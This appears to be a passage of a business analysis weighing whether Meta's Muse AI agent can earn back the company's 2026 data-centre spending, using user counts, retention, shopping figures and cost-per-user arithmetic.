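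Meta already earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American who uses its apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more than that over time. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, took this to mean that Muse would bring in more per user than the apps do. Eastmoney's translation includes a clarification that the Muse figure covers what Muse users generate across all of Meta's apps. If that is right, it would include Instagram and Facebook advertising that Meta would have sold without Muse.

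Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI* that Zuckerberg wants to start making money from the agent sooner because of its running costs. This is unusual for Meta, which could let earlier apps grow for years before selling much advertising in them because each extra user cost it very little.

### How many people use it

By 21 October, more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, including people who tried it once and never came back. About a quarter of them use it on a given day, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. Meta's other apps had 3.64 billion daily users in September.

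Zuckerberg said that Muse's early retention, the share of people who keep using the product, was more than twice that of Threads, Meta's rival to X, when Threads started. He added that retention had improved further with Muse Wonder, released nine days earlier. In Osmonbekov's article the comparison comes directly after the ten million figure and seems to refer to it, but Eastmoney's fuller version makes clear that he meant retention.

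More than a quarter of users do some shopping with Muse, and the $200 average purchase includes travel bookings. Zuckerberg also said that Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, had never seen so much traffic from a single service. That suggests many people have trusted Muse with financial information, but he didn't say how many.

Growth may have slowed since then. Muse had an estimated 11.2 million accounts in late November, about a month after the results call, even though it had launched in Japan in the meantime. The estimate and Zuckerberg's figure may count accounts differently, so the comparison is rough.

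Meta has not published the number of paying users, the total value of the purchases, or Muse's revenue.

### What it would take to earn one per cent

One per cent of $130 billion, the low end of the July forecast, is $1.3 billion. Muse could bring in that much in a year from any one of these:

- 5.4 million people paying $20 a month
- 1.1 million people paying $100 a month
- a 5% fee on $26 billion of sales

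The 5% is an assumption, and none of these figures allows for the cost of running the agent.

The first would require about half of the people who had set up Muse by 21 October to pay, which is very unlikely because most people can use it for free. The fee would require 130 million purchases of $200 each a year. If a quarter of ten million users shopped with Muse, each shopper would have to spend $200 every week. If each spent $200 a month instead, Meta would collect $300 million a year on $6 billion of purchases, which is less than a quarter of one per cent of $130 billion.

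Data centres and chips last for several years, so Meta has that long to earn the money back. If they last five years on average, Meta would have to recover a fifth of the $130 billion each year, which is 20 times the amounts above. It would need 108 million people paying $20 a month, or a 5% fee on $520 billion of annual sales. About a billion people live in the places where Muse had launched by early December, so more than one in ten would have to subscribe. This would cover only the spending of 2026, and Meta will certainly spend more in 2027.

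### What each user costs

PYMNTS notes that Muse costs more to run than a chatbot. Its repeated calls to the model and its virtual machines add to the cost. Zuckerberg acknowledged on the call that Muse uses a huge amount of computing power, and Eastmoney's summary links this to Meta's decision not to release it everywhere at once.

Meta has not disclosed the running cost per user. If it were $5 a month, one user in four would have to buy the $20 monthly subscription for Meta to cover its running costs, and Meta would still have recovered none of its spending on data centres.

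Zuckerberg expects Muse to use computing power at least ten times as efficiently within a year. The same user would then cost Meta 50 cents a month, and Meta would need only one user in 40 to subscribe. He thinks Muse could be very profitable within a few years if efficiency keeps improving that quickly.

Cheaper models such as Muse Ember could plausibly make Muse much more efficient, but people may also give a better agent more to do. If Muse became ten times as efficient and each user gave it five times as much work, the cost per user would only halve. Phone calls and Muse Wonder are likely to increase use.

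### Could Muse become large enough?

The optimistic case depends on Muse reaching far more people. Meta is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion users over the next several years, and it already reaches them through WhatsApp and Instagram. Its 2026 revenue will be about $70 per daily user of its apps worldwide. If Muse earned $70 a year from each of a billion people, it would bring in $70 billion, about half of Meta's expected capital spending in 2026. That would be a very good return if running costs were low, but Muse would need almost a hundred times as many users as it had in October.

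Zuckerberg also argues that the network becomes more useful as it grows, because people's agents will be able to work with each other and with businesses' agents. A restaurant has little reason to set up an agent for a few hundred local Muse users, but might do so for half the town. This could help Muse grow quickly once enough businesses have set up agents.

On the call, analysts pressed Meta about the shortage of computing power for Muse and about friction with shops. PayPal, Shopify, Stripe and Ticketmaster work with the agent, but Amazon has blocked it, so Meta can't collect fees on purchases there. PYMNTS cites OpenAI's Instant Checkout, a since-closed feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, as a sign that signing up shops does not guarantee that customers will buy. Muse's early sales are better evidence of demand than OpenAI had, at least by Zuckerberg's account. But shops were not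 yet paying Meta for those sales, and some may leave when they have to.

The fee could also reduce revenue from advertising, Meta's main business. A shop that pays Meta when Muse sells a kettle may spend less advertising it on Instagram. If a $72 kettle brought Meta a fee of $3.60 but cost it $3 in lost advertising, Muse would have added only 60 cents before computing costs. No public figures show whether this is happening.

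Meta committed much of the money before it had an agent to sell. In October, its chief executive told the podcast Cheeky Pint that at the end of 2025 the company had been about to spend $100 billion or $200 billion without having seen the models. He recalled asking Wang, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?"

If Muse disappoints, Meta has other uses for the computers. It can sell other companies access to its models, and it already uses AI to choose which posts and ads people see. In the third quarter, it showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Susan Li attributed the higher price partly to better-performing ads and partly to a stronger economy, so AI does not account for all of the extra $13 billion in revenue. But if AI was responsible for even a tenth of it, that would be $1.3 billion in three months, as much as 5.4 million Muse subscribers would pay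 in a year. Meta had good reason to say in October that its investments were "paying off", but most of the evidence is still in advertising.
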